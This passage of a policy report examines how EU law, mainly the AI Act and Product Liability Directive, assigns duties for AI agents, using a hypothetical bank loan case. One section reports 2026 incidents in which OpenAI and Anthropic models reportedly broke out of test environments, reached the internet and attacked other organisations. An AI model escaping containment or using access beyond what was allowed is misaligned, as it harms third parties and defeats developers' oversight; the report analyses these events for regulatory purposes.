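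It also remains unclear who should do what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, summarises a meeting of more than 400 participants and lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the issues that still need clarifying. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The draft should help organisations describe attacks in the same terms, but it doesn't assign responsibility for preventing them.

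### How many operators have policies, and whether they work

There is little data on operators' policies. Salesforce found that 54% of organisations have a central governance framework, but this doesn't show whether they enforce their rules. Knight Capital, for example, had an account limit but failed to enforce it. The share of organisations with a policy that is both written and enforced is probably below 54%. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners before either guide existed, and asked about their priorities rather than their policies.

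Neither guide presents evidence that operators who follow it have fewer incidents. IMDA drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and invited organisations to submit case studies, so its examples probably overrepresent projects that went well. The reported benefits are mostly savings. Cyber Sierra, for instance, says its agents cut the time needed to fill in a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

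The best available evidence is about individual measures, such as the shrinking authority that Tripathi and colleagues tested. But they measured blocked actions in an experiment, not harm in a working company.

An operator could measure a policy's effect by introducing it to some teams before others, ideally in random order, and comparing the results. Serious incidents may be too rare for this. If one occurs in every 10,000 tasks and a policy halves the rate, then over 100,000 tasks each, teams without the policy would have about ten incidents and teams with it about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Near-misses would provide more data. NIST, NSA and CISA define these as events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident, and recommend setting criteria for scoring their severity. If there were ten near-misses for every incident, the same comparison would be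 between about 100 and 50 near-misses, a difference that would rarely be due to chance.

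## What European Union law requires of operators

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the voluntary guidance from Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies. It entered into force in August 2024. The Act has no separate rules for agents or multi-agent systems, but covers both through its general duties for AI systems. The duties that matter most to a company running agents don't start until December 2027.

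### Roles under the AI Act

In the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 3* applies the word "operator" to providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives, not only to the party that runs a system. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), this broad category lets the law set common rules for everyone involved while matching other duties to each party's role and control.

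Most companies that use agents are deployers, providers or both. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds an agent for its own use is therefore both. Someone who uses a system privately is not a deployer, so Laura would have none of a deployer's duties if she had her own assistant file her claim for spoiled food.

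The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for uses on a fixed list, such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the list but don't bind the courts. Under the draft, a claims system like Allianz's Project Nemo would not be high-risk if it ran in Europe. The list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance. Even for health insurance, the draft excludes systems that check whether a claim is valid or calculate the payment.

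### Dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses on the list, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
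| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission wanted to link the start of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to the completion of technical standards and guidance. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE. Companies therefore know when their duties begin, but not yet exactly what some of those duties require. The Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on who is responsible when several companies contribute to one system.

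### A bank with three agents

Suppose Marta asks her bank for a €12,000 loan to repair her roof. A document agent extracts her income from her payslips. An identity agent run by another company confirms who she is and finds her credit history. A scoring agent then estimates how likely she is to repay, and a loan officer decides whether to approve the loan. The bank built the document and scoring agents using a general-purpose model from an AI company.

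This system is high-risk because its purpose is to assess a person's creditworthiness. The European Commission's draft excludes loans for leisure or travel, but this loan is for a roof repair. The loan officer's involvement doesn't change the classification, since human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. The bank can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among agents either, because the draft treats agents that coordinate through linked actions as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

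It is less clear whether the high-risk rules cover the identity agent. The Act exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as tools that spot forged identity cards or payslips. The draft applies this exemption even when the result later feeds into a credit assessment. A tool that only detected forgeries might therefore be exempt. But this agent also retrieves the credit history on which Marta's score depends, so the bank would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

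### Who is the provider of the combined system

The bank is the provider because it joined the three agents and put the combined system into service under its own name. It is also the deployer. Before launch, it has to assess whether the whole system complies with the Act, including the part it doesn't run. The identity company is a supplier, and the AI company has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

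If the bank had bought a finished scoring system, the seller would be the provider and the bank only the deployer. Under *Article 25*, in the same Commission edition, the provider's duties would pass to the bank if it did any of the following:

- put its own name on the high-risk system
- made a substantial modification to it
- turned a system that wasn't high-risk into one that was, for instance by using a general office assistant to score borrowers

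Adding another company's identity agent could be a substantial modification, depending on whether the seller's original assessment planned for it and whether it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements.

When the duties pass to the bank, the first provider must still help. Since the July amendment, this explicitly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the first provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that sell general-purpose assistants therefore have a good reason to rule out credit scoring in their terms. Under the European Commission's draft, however, such a clause isn't enough if the seller's advertising or examples promote that use.

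The bank must also have a written agreement with the identity company that specifies the information, technical access and help the bank needs to comply. Singapore's framework only recommends such an agreement. The EU requirement doesn't apply to free and open-source tools, unless they are general-purpose models.

### Oversight by the loan officer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A loan officer overseeing such a system, for example, must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its result and stop it safely. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

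Making people aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI output, may not do much to reduce it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much of the duty to raise awareness on providers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the conditions in which people use it cause the bias. The paper proposes that technical standards draw on research about how people work with AI and hold deployers accountable as well as providers.

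Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require the bank to measure how many errors its loan officers catch. A regulator could argue that an officer with 30 seconds per application lacks the necessary support, but the bank could reply that the officer had training and the authority to say no. Planting known errors and counting how many the officers catch would provide better evidence than either argument.

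The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their biometric data, such as their faces. Before acting on such a match, a deployer normally needs two qualified people to confirm it separately, which the Act does not require for refusing a loan.

### Logs and incident reports

Suppose the identity agent confuses Marta with a woman of the same name who has unpaid debts. The scoring agent gives Marta a low score and the loan officer refuses the loan. To find the error, an investigator needs the identity agent's log as well as the bank's.

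Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of part of the Act, shows that providers have a similar duty. The bank must therefore keep the logs of its own two agents. It doesn't control the identity company's servers, and the company may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system. Unless the company's contract requires it to keep its logs, the record of the decisive mistake could disappear. The bank would also struggle to meet Article 12 of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically.

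Six months may also be too short, because Marta might discover the mix-up only when another lender refuses her a year later. Banks must keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

The Act also requires the bank to tell Marta that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on her loan. The notice gives her a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't reveal that another company's agent supplied the wrong history.

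Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The deadline is 10 days if someone dies and 2 days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single case of mistaken identity probably wouldn't qualify, but a system that unlawfully refused women more often than men could.

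Because the bank is both provider and deployer, it has to report on itself. If it were only a deployer, it would have to inform the seller first and then the authority. The bank can report wrongly refused loans only if it notices them, which requires comparing refusals across groups and rechecking a sample.

### Agents that choose new partners

The bank's assessment covers the three agents it knew about. Suppose the usual identity service is unavailable, and the scoring agent instead uses an agent from a public registry, run by an operator the bank doesn't know.

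A change after launch counts as a substantial modification if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the system's purpose counts too. If the bank had tested two backup services and included them in its assessment, switching to one of them would be a planned change. Switching to a stranger's agent would be unplanned, and the bank would have no written agreement with its operator and no evidence of how often the agent confuses people with the same name. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, which nobody can complete while Marta waits for an answer. In practice, the bank should let its agents choose only from an approved list.

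The law is harder to apply if the bank bought the system. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider when it makes a substantial modification. The article doesn't settle whether the bank "makes" a change that its agent chose on its own. If the bank does, it could take on a provider's duties without knowing it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes real supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles.

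The Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, and human oversight has to address the risks of such misuse. The bank therefore couldn't excuse a failure just by pointing out that another company's agent was involved.

### Agents that left their test environments

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, but events in the summer of 2026 have tested the Act's rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Next Web called the OpenAI incident the first documented case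 of an autonomous agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

In both failures, the test environment should have kept the models away from other organisations' computers but left them a way to reach the internet. Each laboratory had built the model, was running the test and controlled the environment, so it was clearly responsible for containment.

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate a model directly and request access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

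By late August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. The enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers took effect.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches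 had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources, cited by Stanciuc, say formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

### The dispute over the research exemption

The Act may not cover these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company is still using only for research or development. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Commission had no authority over the tests.

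The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The agents did end up on real companies' systems, but an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, since neither laboratory meant to test its model on anyone else's computers.

The Commission has a better argument about the company's duties than about the test itself. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among them. The Act's introductory recitals call for measures throughout a model's lifecycle. On this view, poor containment during internal research can be evidence that a provider failed to manage risk, a possibility Bloomberg's sources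 mentioned.

If the models were already on the market when the laboratories tested them, the provider's duties applied and the exemption for testing before release is a weak defence. If they weren't, the wording of the exemption favours the companies. That would be awkward, because a laboratory may test its most capable and least understood models before it sells them. The Commission could clarify the exemption in guidelines, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision on what it means.

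Other laws still apply to exempt research, though they fit these incidents imperfectly. EU rules on computer crime require member states to punish people who intentionally gain unauthorised access to a system. If nobody at the laboratory intended the access, a prosecutor would struggle to prove the offence. A hacked company could sue for negligence under national law, and the court would decide whether the laboratory had taken reasonable care to isolate the test.

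### Who pays for harm

Fines go to public authorities, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some victims a right to claim compensation. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose a home-heating agent relies on another company's weather agent and turns off the heating during a frost, and a pipe bursts in the owner's flat. If both companies' products were defective and contributed to the damage, the owner can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies divide the cost between themselves. The owner therefore doesn't need to find the single decisive error, which automatic methods often miss.

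Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it and of any ability it has to learn after sale. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act contains a similar rule.

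But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss, and businesses can't claim at all. The directive therefore wouldn't compensate Marta for a wrongly refused loan, PocketOS for its deleted database, a hacked company for its repairs, or Nadia's employer for the $1,150 that went to the wrong supplier. These victims have to rely on contracts, data protection law or national rules on negligence.

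A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive that the Commission put forward in 2022, would have helped some of them bring claims based on fault. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court could have presumed the causal link. Courts could also have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Marta would now have to prove under her own country's rules how the bank's fault led to the refusal, and national rules differ across the EU.

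### Whether agents need new rules

The European Commission currently considers the AI Act's existing definitions sufficient to cover AI agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls these views preliminary and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety of agents.

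*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) supports much of this position. The Act defines AI by what it does, so lawmakers don't have to rewrite the definition for each new design. The paper accepts that tool use and multi-step planning increase some risks, but finds that the existing framework already addresses them in principle.

Older laws also protect borrowers like Marta. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, a year before the AI Act's duties for credit scoring. It lets borrowers assessed by automated processing ask the lender for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision. Data protection law restricts decisions based only on automated processing. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the restriction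 merely by having another company's software calculate the score.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the Act's division between provider and deployer breaks down when companies assemble agents from parts. A deployer that takes an open model, lets it act in a loop and connects it to a live database has changed what the system can do. The paper also argues that the original developer can't foresee the agent's individual steps.

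The first objection is weaker for a high-risk use, because Article 25 can make that deployer the provider. It is stronger outside the high-risk list, where a company can give an agent access to a customer database or thousands of email addresses and have few duties under the Act. An agent's unpredictable steps aren't a complete excuse either, since confusing two people with the same name is as ordinary a risk as confusing Nadia's two suppliers.

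New rules would be most useful where responsibility depends on finding an unknown party. If a stranger's agent supplies false information, neither the bank nor Marta may be able to discover who operates it, and the operator may be using it privately and so not be a deployer. It would help to require agents to carry a verifiable link to a responsible person or organisation, and to require every company in a chain to preserve its part of the log. Both requirements would also burden the operators of harmless agents, which is a reason to start with agents that can spend money, change records or affect people's rights.

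US law relies more on existing statutes, state laws and the courts. A US lender that refuses Marta must give her specific reasons, or tell her she can ask for them, whether a person or an agent assessed her. Most states also recognise contracts that software makes without human review, so a company may have to honour an order its purchasing agent placed. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires developers to report certain safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that harmed only computer systems would not qualify on that ground.
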